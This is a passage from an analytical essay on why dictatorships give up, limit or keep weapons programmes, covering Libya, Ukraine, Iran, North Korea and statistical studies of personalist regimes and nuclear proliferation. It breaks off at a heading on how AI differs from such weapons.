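The benefit to Syrians was smaller. Assad's forces went on killing people with gas, and killed far more with shells and conventional bombs. Critics argue that the agreement helped him survive by removing the threat of American intervention. They may be right, although Obama had planned only a short campaign. But after 2014 Assad could no longer fight a long chemical war with the stocks he had declared. Islamic State overran much of eastern Syria in the summer of 2014 and went on to use mustard agent of its own, but it could not capture the declared arsenal. Nor could anyone who reached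 Assad's abandoned bases in December 2024.

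## What became of governments that disarmed or stopped short

Some governments disarmed and came to no harm, but people seldom mention them. Many people conclude that disarming is a mistake for a dictator from a few better-known cases, in which governments gave up very different things. Gaddafi was dead less than eight years after he agreed with Britain and the United States to give up his weapons programmes. Russia invaded Ukraine, which had sent its Soviet warheads back to Russia. In 2026 American and Israeli air strikes killed the supreme leader of Iran, who had stopped short of building a bomb, while the Kim family, which built one, still rules North Korea.

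### Why a threat needs an assurance

The political scientist Reid Pauly, who studied the pressure on South Africa, Iraq and Libya, has tried to explain why rulers defy threats they believe. American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time, by the counts he cites in *When Do Threats Work?*. The usual explanations for failure are that the ruler thought the threat was a bluff or thought he could withstand the punishment. Pauly adds that the ruler may expect to be punished even if he complies. A threat therefore works only if it comes with an assurance, which the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* words as "if you comply, I will not harm you."

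A simple inequality captures the idea, though Pauly does not use one. Suppose that punishment would cost the ruler *H* and that the weapon is worth *V* to him. He thinks the chance of punishment is *p* if he refuses and *q* if he complies. Complying makes sense only if

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *V*

Moving an army to his border raises *p*, but it may also raise *q*, because it suggests that the other side wants a war. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. Under the same formula, a very frightened ruler may give way on a weak promise, since a small gap between *p* and *q* is enough when *H* is enormous. Disarmament is an especially hard case because a ruler who gives up his weapons becomes easier to attack, so complying can itself raise *q*.

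Pauly gives three reasons why rulers expect punishment after complying. The threatening government may have other demands and keep its sanctions until all are met, as South Africa's leaders expected over apartheid. An ally or a legislature may punish the ruler independently. The ruler may also fear that confessing will reveal new offences, as Saddam Hussein did. A government can reduce these fears by tying each penalty to a single demand, restraining its allies, and showing the ruler how much it already knows. Pauly suggests that American officials give assurances too little thought. He counted thirteen times as many threats as assurances in the National Security Strategy documents published since 1987.

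### Gaddafi's overthrow

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and by mid-March his army was closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American, French and British forces began bombing his troops two days later. In April the leaders of the three countries wrote in a joint newspaper article that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. In October NATO aircraft hit his convoy as he fled Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

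Pauly considers this a breach of the 2003 bargain, and Britain had also promised in writing not to use force against Libya. The three governments could answer that the bargain covered weapons and terrorism, and that nobody had promised to stand by while Gaddafi attacked his own cities. However, the White House does not seem to have considered the question in those terms, or much at all. In his memoir, Barack Obama recalls a few younger staffers worrying that countries like Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons. Other participants' memoirs barely mention the subject. Bush and Blair, who had personally approved the effort to reassure Gaddafi in 2003, had both left office by 2011.

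Other governments noticed, and Ludovica Castelli, writing for the Stimson Center, describes how quickly Libya went from a supposed model of disarmament to a warning. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West in return for the equivalent of sweets. North Korea's government called the bargain a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. Högklint thinks the intervention would have looked less like a plot if Western governments had rewarded Libya properly in the years before it. This seems doubtful, because the film of Gaddafi's death probably made a stronger impression on other dictators than the pace of arms sales to Libya.

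Giving up the nuclear programme probably did not cause Gaddafi's fall. He faced a revolt that had nothing to do with weapons, and he had never had a bomb. Khan's network collapsed early in 2004, before it had delivered essential centrifuge parts. If he had refused the bargain, he would most likely have met the revolt with a weaker economy and machinery he could not use. A working bomb would not have stopped crowds in Benghazi, but it might have kept foreign aircraft away. That would have mattered a great deal, because the rebels were losing before the bombing began. But Gaddafi had no realistic way of getting a bomb by 2011. He still had mustard shells he had hidden from inspectors, but they could not deter anyone because nobody knew about them.

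This reply deals with the claim that disarming doomed Gaddafi, but it is less helpful to the next ruler considering disarmament, who has to judge how long an American promise will last.

### The promises to Ukraine

Ukraine was not a dictatorship, but dictators can learn from how other governments treated it. In 1991 it inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, but Moscow held the launch codes, as it did for Kazakhstan's weapons, so Kyiv was never able to use them. Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles, and their engineers might eventually have found a way around the codes. But Ukraine had no plant to make replacement warheads, and the long-range missiles were designed to hit the United States, which made them a poor deterrent against Russia.

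Some people thought Ukraine should try to keep its nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Russia might one day attack and that no other country would give Ukraine a meaningful security guarantee. American and European governments warned that keeping the weapons would make Ukraine an outcast when it needed loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

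Ukraine asked the United States for a binding security guarantee and did not get one. In the Budapest Memorandum, signed in December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to go to the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. None of them promised to fight for Ukraine, which is why American lawyers insisted on the English word "assurances", although the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that normally means "guarantees". According to Högklint, Russia said in 2011 that the memorandum was not binding, and the United States said the same in 2013.

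Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and sent forces into the Donbas in eastern Ukraine, then began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the text of the Budapest Memorandum plainly contradicts him. Britain and the United States did not break their promises in the same way, since they sent weapons and money and had never offered troops. Russia's nuclear arsenal was one of the main reasons they did not send troops.

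In the memorandum, Russia promised not to harm Ukraine if it disarmed, and later broke that promise. Ukraine also wanted its Western partners to promise to defend it, but they refused. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that a former imperial ruler's promises may be worth little, and that vague Western support is a poor substitute for an alliance. It is weaker evidence that Ukraine should have kept the warheads, because Russia might have intervened in the 1990s to stop it from taking control of them.

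Högklint goes further and says that nuclear weapons have proved to be the only sure way for a country to stay safe. But Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, and Iran has fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, so nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. They may still prevent conquest, which is what Ukraine feared.

### Iran's halt in 2003

Iran's rulers more than once limited a nuclear programme that could have led to a bomb, though they never had one to give up. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who took power in the 1979 revolution, thought nuclear weapons incompatible with Islam, and the shah's nuclear work stopped for several years. Then Saddam invaded and used poison gas on Iranian troops. Iran secretly began trying to enrich uranium in 1985, while Khomeini was still supreme leader. By about 2000, under Khamenei, it had an organised project called the AMAD Plan,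 with a budget of $100 million and orders to build five warheads.

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge in August 2002, and the following spring American troops overthrew Saddam in neighbouring Iraq. Khamenei met his advisers that autumn. Some wanted to make concessions and others wanted to race for a weapon, and he chose a middle course. Iran suspended enrichment, accepted wider inspections and dissolved the AMAD Plan.

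American intelligence agencies reported in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had stopped work on a weapon in 2003. Papers that Israeli agents stole from Tehran in 2018 indicate that the leadership had also decided to continue some of the research, partly under civilian cover and partly in secret. Israel wanted to discredit the nuclear agreement then in force and chose which papers to show, so they need support from elsewhere. The IAEA's finding that Iran continued computer modelling relevant to a nuclear explosive until 2009 supports them. Khamenei had stopped the organised effort to build a bomb but kept the people and knowledge needed to resume it.

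The timing suggests that he was afraid of being next after Saddam. Pauly accepts in *When Do Threats Work?* that Iran made these concessions without any American assurance, which counts against his theory, but he notes that they were only partial. The timing also fits another explanation, that the programme lost part of its purpose when the invasion of Iraq removed the enemy whose gas attacks had revived Iran's interest in the bomb. But Iran's leaders still had a powerful reason to want a deterrent, with American armies on two of their borders, so fear of invasion probably did more to stop the work than relief at Saddam's fall.

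### Khamenei's religious ruling

Iranian officials preferred a religious explanation. In 2005 they told the IAEA that Khamenei had issued a fatwa, a ruling on Islamic law, forbidding the production, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons. Sceptics reply that nobody has published a formal text from the time of the halt, and that some of Khamenei's later statements condemned only the use of such weapons. A jurist can also change his mind. Secret nuclear work had begun despite Khomeini's objections, and the AMAD Plan had run for years under Khamenei himself.

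In 2021 Iran's intelligence minister, Mahmoud Alavi, confirmed on television that Khamenei's ruling against nuclear weapons stood, but warned that a "cornered cat" might behave differently. The ruling was a limited constraint. Khamenei had committed himself in public, so ordering a bomb would have embarrassed him and given his opponents in the government an argument. But a moral objection does not explain why he stopped the work in the autumn of 2003 and not in 2000. Since his death, the ruling is an even weaker guide to what Iran will do, because his successor can issue a different one.

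### The 2015 agreement and the American withdrawal

Iran resumed enrichment after talks with European governments failed, and the UN imposed sanctions from 2006. In July 2015 Iran signed an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It promised to keep enrichment below 4 per cent, far short of the roughly 90 per cent usual for weapons, to ship out most of its enriched uranium and to give inspectors much more access. In return the other governments lifted the sanctions tied to its nuclear programme.

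Khamenei accepted all this less than four years after Gaddafi's death, despite having ridiculed him for trusting the same governments. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to Pauly's book, attributes the agreement largely to better assurance. Obama's negotiators separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, legislation limited Congress's power to block sanctions relief, and Israel had decided not to attack for the time being. Others give more credit to the election of Hassan Rouhani, a moderate, as Iran's president in 2013, and to Obama's willingness to let Iran enrich some uranium. Rouhani's election cannot have started the process, because secret talks in Oman had begun the year before. The enrichment concession is a stronger explanation, since Iran refused when the United States demanded in 2025 that it stop enriching altogether.

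President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, although his own administration had certified that Iran was complying. He restored the sanctions and issued twelve demands, which covered Iran's missiles and regional allies as well as its nuclear work. Iran's oil exports had fallen to a low of just over a million barrels a day before the agreement. In 2020 they fell below half a million, so the economic pressure was at least as great as when it had led Iran to negotiate. This time Iran responded by enriching uranium beyond the agreed limit, first to about 4.5 per cent, then to 20 and later to 60.

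This is about as close to an experiment as the history of sanctions offers. The same supreme leader faced similar or worse pressure from the same country and did the opposite. Pauly argues that Khamenei did so because he no longer believed compliance would bring relief. Khamenei said as much, but the American demands had also grown, and he might have rejected twelve demands even from a president he trusted. The loss of trust is clearer under President Biden, who wanted to restore the old agreement on roughly the same terms. By summer 2021, negotiators had settled most of the technical questions, and Iran was asking for a written commitment that no later president would withdraw. An American official said this sounded reasonable but was a commitment "that no real democracy can make."

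### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a level with little civilian use. American intelligence agencies still believed that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons effort he suspended in 2003. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, with another round of American–Iranian talks due at the weekend. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The campaign lasted twelve days, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA.

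On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, once more during negotiations. They killed Khamenei on the first day, and Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called on Iranians to overthrow their government. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) records a ceasefire on 8 April and the first face-to-face talks between the United States and Iran in 47 years, held in Pakistan. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war, but the ceasefire broke down on 8 July and intermittent fighting followed.

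Iran was complying with the old agreement in 2018, but by 2025 it had spent six years breaking the agreement's limits and had given inspectors poor answers about undeclared material. Defenders of the strikes can reasonably say that nobody needs so much 60 per cent uranium for power stations. But the attacks, which came in the middle of talks, made any later American assurance much harder to believe and gave Khamenei a very strong reason to think that *q* was close to *p*.

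### Iran at the end of 2026

The Iranian government survived. On 9 March it named Khamenei's son Mojtaba supreme leader, a secretive 56-year-old cleric with close ties to the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). DW (2026) reported that the strike that killed his father had disfigured him, and that he was still out of public view when Iran buried his father in July. Security officials and experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that month that the new leadership was more entrenched and hard-line than the old. The war killed the man who had halted the weapons project in 2003, and it is uncertain whether his successors share his caution.

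Outsiders know very little about Iran's nuclear programme. In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets bombed in June 2025. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. The agency called the lack of information a "serious proliferation concern" (Shapiro, *UN watchdog raises ‘serious proliferation concern’ over Iranian nuclear facilities*, 2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded access and warned that nobody had verified the uranium stockpile (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

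Iran showed no sign of giving way in early December. Its mission in Vienna rejected a proposed 3 per cent ceiling on enrichment, arguing that the NPT sets no such limit (PressTV, *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment*, 2026). The next day Mohammad Eslami, the head of its nuclear organisation, said that there were no IAEA inspectors in the country, that the leader had not authorised talks, and that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged sites (PressTV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). PressTV is Iranian state television and had every reason to make the country sound undaunted.

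None of this proves that Iran has decided to build a bomb. Its government may be hiding weapons work, but it may also be hiding how much it lost, or keeping the location of its uranium from the air forces that would bomb it. Saddam's missing records misled analysts in a similar way. Iran's diplomats still argue from the text of the NPT, which suggests that the government sees some advantage in remaining a member. But inspectors know far less about Iran's uranium now than they did before the bombing. If the new leaders want a weapon, they have a stronger motive than Khamenei had and fewer people watching them.

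### North Korea's reasons for keeping the bomb

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and let inspectors monitor them. In return, it was to receive two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, and fuel oil until they were ready. The two countries were also to move towards normal relations. The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, but the power reactors fell far behind schedule, American sanctions mostly stayed in place, and North Korea secretly began to acquire equipment for enriching uranium.

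In January 2002 President George W. Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" with Iraq and Iran. That October American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment programme. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. Each side could accuse the other of breaking its word first. North Korea's secret enrichment was the more serious breach, because it gave the country a second route to the bomb while the first was frozen.

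In another bargain in 2007, North Korea agreed to declare and disable its nuclear programmes. In return, it recovered $25 million in frozen funds and received oil and some sanctions relief, and the United States took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. By 2009 North Korea had gone back on its commitments, according to Högklint, who sees its survival as an argument for other authoritarian leaders to get nuclear weapons and keep them.

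Nuclear weapons may help protect North Korea, but it had avoided an American attack for half a century before it had a bomb. The Clinton administration considered striking Yongbyon in 1994 and was deterred largely by the prospect of a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. China, North Korea's ally, would also have objected to American troops on its border. Gaddafi had no comparable ally or means of retaliation. A ruler who sought nuclear weapons without such protection might have his reactor bombed long before he had one, as happened to Saddam and Assad.

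North Korean officials have often defended their nuclear policy by citing what they see as other governments' mistakes. In 2016 the state news agency said that Saddam and Gaddafi could not escape destruction after giving up their nuclear programmes. In 2018, shortly before Trump was due to meet Kim Jong Un, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea's disarmament. A North Korean vice-minister replied that it was absurd to compare a state with nuclear weapons to Libya, which had only been at an early stage of developing them. He was right about Libya, but this weakens his government's favourite example, because it means Gaddafi had no nuclear deterrent to give up.

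North Korea wrote its nuclear status into its constitution in 2023. On 7 June 2026, the day before a visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, called that status "absolutely non-negotiable", according to Space War's *North Korea nuclear programme 'absolutely non-negotiable'*. A week later, after South Korean and American officials repeated that denuclearisation was still their goal, the government called it an "irreversibly finalized" matter, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea calls denuclearization an 'irreversibly finalized' matter* (2026). Governments sometimes abandon positions they have called final, but North Korea has many more finished weapons than South Africa had, and Kim Jong Un has no plans to hand over power as de Klerk did.

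### A lesson or an excuse

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon five years before Gaddafi fell, so his fall cannot explain its decision to build one. Nor can the invasion of Iraq explain its withdrawal from the NPT, which North Korea had announced two months earlier. Both events may have made its leaders surer that they had chosen correctly. They also gave officials a public justification that sounded more reasonable than simply wanting to keep the weapons. Without records of what the Kims said in private, nobody can tell how far they believed this justification.

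Iran's record is a better test because its government did bargain after Gaddafi's death. If Gaddafi's fate had convinced Khamenei that every agreement with the United States was a trap, he would not have accepted one in 2015. He probably aimed his 2011 mockery of Gaddafi mostly at Iranians who wanted to make concessions. The American withdrawal in 2018 affected his actions much more visibly, which suggests that rulers learn more from promises broken to them than from those broken to others.

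The list of warnings is also selective, because most governments that disarmed or stopped short came to no harm as a result. South Africa gave up a working arsenal, and nobody attacked it afterwards. De Klerk shared a Nobel Peace Prize with Mandela. Nazarbayev stayed in office until 2019, and Kazakhstan has kept its borders. South Korea grew rich under American protection after Park's retreat, and Taiwan still buys American weapons.

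That average would not comfort a dictator whom the United States regards as an enemy, because none of the governments that did well was in that position. The United States did regard Saddam, Gaddafi, Assad and Khamenei as enemies, and each had destroyed, surrendered or limited at least part of a weapons programme. Three of them died violently and Assad fled to Moscow, though the causes differed. The United States invaded Iraq because it thought Saddam still had weapons, and attacked Iran partly because Khamenei had kept so much uranium. Rebels overthrew both Gaddafi and Assad, though Assad lasted eleven years after his agreement. American hostility may explain both why these men came under pressure to disarm and why their enemies found foreign help, so the concessions may have done little harm. But a ruler in the same position cannot know how he would fare under each choice, and he would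 need an unusually good assurance to take the risk.

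## How often dictatorships seek nuclear weapons and how often they stop

People who study restraint tend to pick rulers like Muammar Gaddafi, Park Chung-hee and Saddam Hussein because all three stopped. Choosing cases this way can mislead about causes. Pressure from a protector may have been decisive in South Korea and Taiwan, but it did not stop Mao Zedong. The Soviet Union, his protector, withdrew its nuclear advisers in 1960, during a famine in China, and Mao tested a bomb four years later. Sanctions and economic trouble came before Gaddafi's bargain, but North Korea had plenty of both and built a bomb anyway.

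A fair count includes the dictators who built the bomb, such as Stalin, Mao and the Kims, and the much larger number who never tried. It also has to define when an attempt begins. In *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) finds that 31 countries have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and ten have acquired weapons they could deliver, so about two-thirds of those that considered a bomb never got one. Two summaries of the paper differ on how many countries launched a programme, with one giving 17 and the other 16. On either count, most of the countries that launched a programme got the bomb.

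The publisher of Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), a study of why countries give up nuclear programmes, gives a more encouraging ratio, saying that roughly three times as many countries have abandoned nuclear weapons or the pursuit of them as have kept arsenals. Nine countries have arsenals now, so the ratio implies that about 27 have given up, which is more than ever launched a programme. It must therefore include countries that had barely begun.

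### Personal rule and the pursuit of the bomb

None of these totals separates dictators from elected governments. For years, statistical studies found that the difference hardly mattered, and Christopher Way had helped to write two of them. Way and Weeks came to think this comparison was too crude because it grouped personalist regimes, which one man controls, with juntas and ruling parties. They compared personalist regimes with all other governments from 1946 to 2009. To identify personalist regimes up to 1999, they used eight questions about a leader's personal control, including whether his heir comes from his own family or clan and whether he has killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers. For later years they used another scholar's classification.

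Way and Weeks measured pursuit in regime-years (one year of one government each) and dropped a country from the data once it had the bomb. They ran the analysis twice, using two lists of nuclear programmes. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of their years, against 2.1 per cent for all other governments. On the other, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 per cent. These percentages come from a January 2012 draft. Their 2014 article also concludes that personalist regimes are "substantially more likely" to pursue the bomb.

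The same figures mean that personalist rulers were not pursuing the bomb in at least 93 per cent of their years. Little of this was restraint, since many of them governed countries that could not have afforded a programme. Way and Weeks therefore repeated the comparison without countries whose economies were smaller than that of any country that had ever started a programme. They also allowed for neighbours, military and industrial resources, and income. The odds of pursuit were still five or six times as high under personalist rule. Other dictatorships did not differ significantly from democracies, so the danger seems to come from one man's control rather than the lack of elections.

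They attribute the difference to such a ruler's fear of both foreign attack and his own generals, and to the lack of colleagues who can object to the cost. Saddam restricted contact between his senior officers so severely that their units could barely train together, and Kim Jong Il kept spending on nuclear weapons while large numbers of North Koreans starved. A finished bomb may also discourage foreign plots to overthrow a dictator, since warheads could go missing in the chaos after his fall.

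Way and Weeks also argue that such a ruler can put up with sanctions, and may even gain by blaming foreigners for his country's troubles. This is the weakest part of their case. They acknowledge in a footnote that other research has found that sanctions destabilise personalist rulers more than party or military ones, because personalist rulers often need foreign income to pay their supporters. Gaddafi's long search for a bargain also suggests that he minded sanctions a good deal.

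### Why adding controls can make the estimate worse

Personalist rulers might seek the bomb because they live in more dangerous places, rather than because of how they rule. Researchers usually control for danger by comparing regimes that face similar amounts of it. But personalist rulers also start more conflicts than others do, and the enemies they make give them a reason to want a bomb. A researcher who compares only regimes with equally violent records therefore leaves out one of the ways personal rule leads to nuclear programmes, and misestimates its total effect.

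Labour economists have the same difficulty with schooling, which raises earnings partly by getting people into better-paid occupations. Comparing graduates with non-graduates in the same occupation misses that part of the benefit, and the resulting estimate can be too large as well as too small.

Way and Weeks therefore measured danger by the number of countries that share a land border with a state or lie within 25 miles of it by sea, which a ruler can hardly change. The estimated effect of personal rule was only somewhat larger when they used records of rivalries and military disputes instead. Something they did not measure could still explain this effect. Many personalist rulers took power by rebellion, for example, and a former rebel may distrust allies and want his own deterrent whatever kind of regime he builds.

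Counting years also gives slow programmes more weight than fast ones. Stalin's programme adds only three years of data before the Soviet test of 1949, while Gaddafi's adds 34 on one of the lists. Libya, North Korea and Iraq together account for 74 years of pursuit on that list. The result held when Way and Weeks removed each of these countries in turn, though removing all three at once would be a harder test.

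They dealt with the problem more directly by looking only at when programmes began. In any given year, a personalist regime without a programme was between 2.4 and 3.2 times as likely as another government to start one. This is a better measure of how much such rulers want the bomb, but it is based on 17 programme starts on one list and 15 on the other. Four of the eight estimates miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

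### What makes governments stop

A government's reasons for stopping a nuclear weapons programme may differ from its reasons for starting it. Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, estimate what makes each step more likely as countries move from no programme to pursuit to finished weapons, or back again. They find that nuclear latency makes a country more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb, but also more likely to give it up. A government that has trained people and working plants loses less by stopping, because it could start again fairly easily.

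The finding fits Ali Khamenei's decision in 2003 to dissolve Iran's organised bomb project but keep its scientists. It fits Gaddafi badly, since he had little ability to start again and let the Americans fly his equipment away. If the finding is right, many reversals are less final than they look, and negotiators who insist that a ruler hand over everything may remove what made stopping acceptable to him.

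Mattiacci and Jones also find that the non-proliferation regime, meaning the NPT and the institutions around it, discourages countries from starting programmes but makes those that already have one less likely to stop. This could be a selection effect, in which the treaty deters less committed rulers and those who go ahead are unusually determined. Nicholas Miller made a similar argument about the threat of sanctions. The treaty could then be working well even though the remaining programmes are very hard to end.

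Mehta compared the rewards and punishments that other governments offered to every state that had engaged in nuclear weapons activity. She concluded that a programme is most likely to end when foreign governments threaten sanctions and also offer rewards that let the ruler save face, while military force remains a possibility. A change of leader can also help, but personalist dictators seldom leave office willingly. Gaddafi, however, made his bargain after 34 years in power.

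These statistics cannot fully separate cause from effect, because governments do not make offers at random. If American officials save their best offers for rulers who already seem willing, rewards will accompany success even when they contribute little to it. The results can also go out of date. Mehta examines three programmes at length, treating India's and North Korea's as failures of persuasion and Iran's as a success because of the 2015 agreement. That agreement has since collapsed, so Iran is no longer so clearly a success.

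### Programmes that were failing anyway

Negotiators may also get credit for ending projects that were already failing. According to the political scientist Jacques Hymans, half or more of the bomb projects begun since 1970 failed outright, and most of those that succeeded took much longer than planned. By one count, every dedicated project launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, while the three later successes took about seventeen. That count depends on excluding Egypt and Sweden, which other scholars include and which never produced a bomb. The slowdown is still surprising, since nuclear equipment and knowledge had become much easier to get.

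Hymans argues that leaders in developing countries undermine the professionalism of their scientists and engineers, and so unintentionally defeat their own plans. A bomb project needs people who will report bad news and check one another's work, and such people are hard to keep when the ruler promotes friends and punishes failure. In 1990 Hussein Kamel ordered an Iraqi bomb within six months, an extreme example of how such rulers manage scientists.

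In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer combines the two lines of research: personalist dictators are more likely to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. Her two main cases, Iraq and Libya, both failed, but Iraq came close to a breakthrough, while Libya struggled even to assemble the equipment it had bought. Both had personalist rulers, so the difference probably lay in their state institutions. Stalin had as much personal power as either country's ruler, but he also had a strong scientific establishment and a bureaucracy that could carry out his orders, and he had a bomb within about four years of Hiroshima.

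A ruler loses less by giving up a failing project. Such a project also lasts longer, which gives foreign governments more time to discover it and the ruler more time to change his mind or die. Stalin's project succeeded too quickly for anyone to have much chance to bargain with him. The dictators on record as having decided to stop therefore mostly had projects that were doing badly. Park's warhead team, for example, had made little progress. The main exception is South Africa, whose project had succeeded, but de Klerk was not a dictator. We cannot tell from these cases how a dictator with competent engineers, a year away from a weapon, would respond to the same offers and threats.

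### Countries that appear on one list and not another

Way and Weeks used two lists. Singh and Way's list distinguishes exploring the idea of a bomb from pursuing one, while Jo and Gartzke's includes only full programmes. The lists differ on several dictatorships.

| Country | Singh and Way, updated | Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Explored 1960–64, pursued 1965–74 | No programme |
| Yugoslavia | Explored 1954–65 and 1974–88 | Programmes 1953–63 and 1982–87 |
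| Argentina | Explored 1968–77, pursued 1978–90 | No programme |
| Brazil | Explored 1953–77, pursued 1978–90 | Programme 1978–90 |
| Spain | Not listed | Not listed |
| Libya | Pursued 1970–2003 | No programme |
| Iraq | Explored from 1976, pursued 1982–95 | Programme 1973–2002 |
| Taiwan | Pursued 1967–77, explored 1987–88 | Programme in 1976 only |

Jo and Gartzke record no nuclear programme under Gaddafi, the best-known dictator to have given one up, but they count Iraq's as continuing for more than a decade after the Gulf War wrecked Saddam's main facilities. Neither list includes Syria, where Israel bombed a reactor in 2007.

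In Egypt, Gamal Abdel Nasser's government became interested in a bomb as Israel built its own reactor. By Singh and Way's dates, Nasser pursued the bomb and his successor, Anwar Sadat, stopped, but Jo and Gartzke record no programme under either ruler. In Yugoslavia, Josip Broz Tito's scientists did work relevant to a bomb in the 1950s, which Jo and Gartzke count as a full programme and Singh and Way do not. Jo and Gartzke also record a second Yugoslav programme beginning in 1982, two years after Tito died, so a collective leadership rather than a personal dictator would have ended it.

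Argentina is the hardest to classify. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, give its programme the usual dates, 1968 to 1990, but argue that Argentina was not trying to build a weapon. In 1973 it chose a Canadian power reactor over a German offer that included the latest enrichment technology. It began enriching uranium in secret only after American laws of 1977 and 1978 had cut off its supply, and it was working towards 20 per cent enrichment, which suits a reactor or a submarine better than a bomb. Brazil, its supposed enemy, was also its partner in resisting foreign controls. The secrecy is still suspicious, and a Belfer Center policy brief counts Argentina among the countries that pursued the bomb. But Argentina's generals signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Brazil in 1980, which they probably would not have done if they had been preparing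 to threaten it.

Brazil is on both lists, though Monteiro and Debs think that it, like Argentina, mainly wanted independence from foreign suppliers. Whether or not they were seeking weapons, neither country is evidence of restraint by dictators, because no dictator ended either programme. Argentina's junta gave up power in 1983 and Brazil's generals in 1985. Two elected presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor de Mello, jointly renounced nuclear tests and agreed to inspections in November 1990.

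Spain may be a better example, although neither list includes it. Francisco Franco's government had scientists study a bomb in the 1960s. Guillermo Velarde, the physicist who led the work, later said that Franco shelved the project because he expected the secret to get out and the United States to impose sanctions. If Velarde was right, Franco did what Miller would predict of a ruler who could foresee the penalty. He is missing from the lists because he stopped so early, and other rulers who stopped early may have left even less evidence.

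### What so few cases can support

On both lists, programmes that ran at least partly under dictators produced a bomb in four countries: the Soviet Union, China, North Korea and Pakistan, where an elected leader started the work and a general finished it. Leaving Iran aside, such programmes ended without a bomb in seven countries on Singh and Way's list and six on Jo and Gartzke's, but only Brazil, Iraq, South Korea and Taiwan are in both groups. An elected president renounced Brazil's programme, a lost war ended Iraq's, and the other two ended mainly because of American pressure.

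Dictatorships have chosen to end about as many nuclear weapons programmes as they have completed. This comparison is rough, and reclassifying one or two countries would change it noticeably. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* gives the same warning about the whole field. Governments hide their programmes, so the dates are uncertain, and small changes to them can reverse a finding.

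In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested 31 factors that earlier studies had called significant. He checked whether each still mattered when he changed the other factors in the calculation, and whether it helped predict cases he had left out. Few explained well who sought the bomb, and even fewer improved the predictions. Etel Solingen, a political scientist known for her case studies of nuclear decisions, welcomed his criticism in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*

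The causes of proliferation may also have changed over time, as Jeffrey Kaplow found when he built statistical models from one period of the nuclear age and tested them on others. This is plausible, since Stalin faced no treaty, inspectors or sanctions laws. An average over 64 years may therefore not describe the present well. In separate work, Kaplow found that members of the non-proliferation regime were more likely to seek the bomb when others had recently broken the rules. If one government's programme encourages another's, the 17 starts amount to fewer than 17 independent pieces of evidence.

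A rival explanation does not depend on the type of regime. Monteiro and Debs argue that a state wants the bomb when it faces a grave threat and no ally offers reliable protection. This would explain why Park, who doubted that the Americans would protect South Korea, sought the bomb, and why democratic Israel did too. It may overlap with the argument about personal rule, because rulers like Saddam and Gaddafi made many enemies and few reliable allies.

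The finding that personalist rulers have been more likely to seek nuclear weapons is still reasonably secure. It appears on both lists, whether one counts years of pursuit or new programmes, and fear of coups is a plausible explanation. The size of the difference is much less certain, and there are too few cases of stopping to estimate the odds for any particular ruler. These studies also cover only nuclear weapons, so they leave out the chemical and biological arsenals about which Hitler, Saddam and Assad made their most important choices.

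## How AI differs from the weapons that were given up

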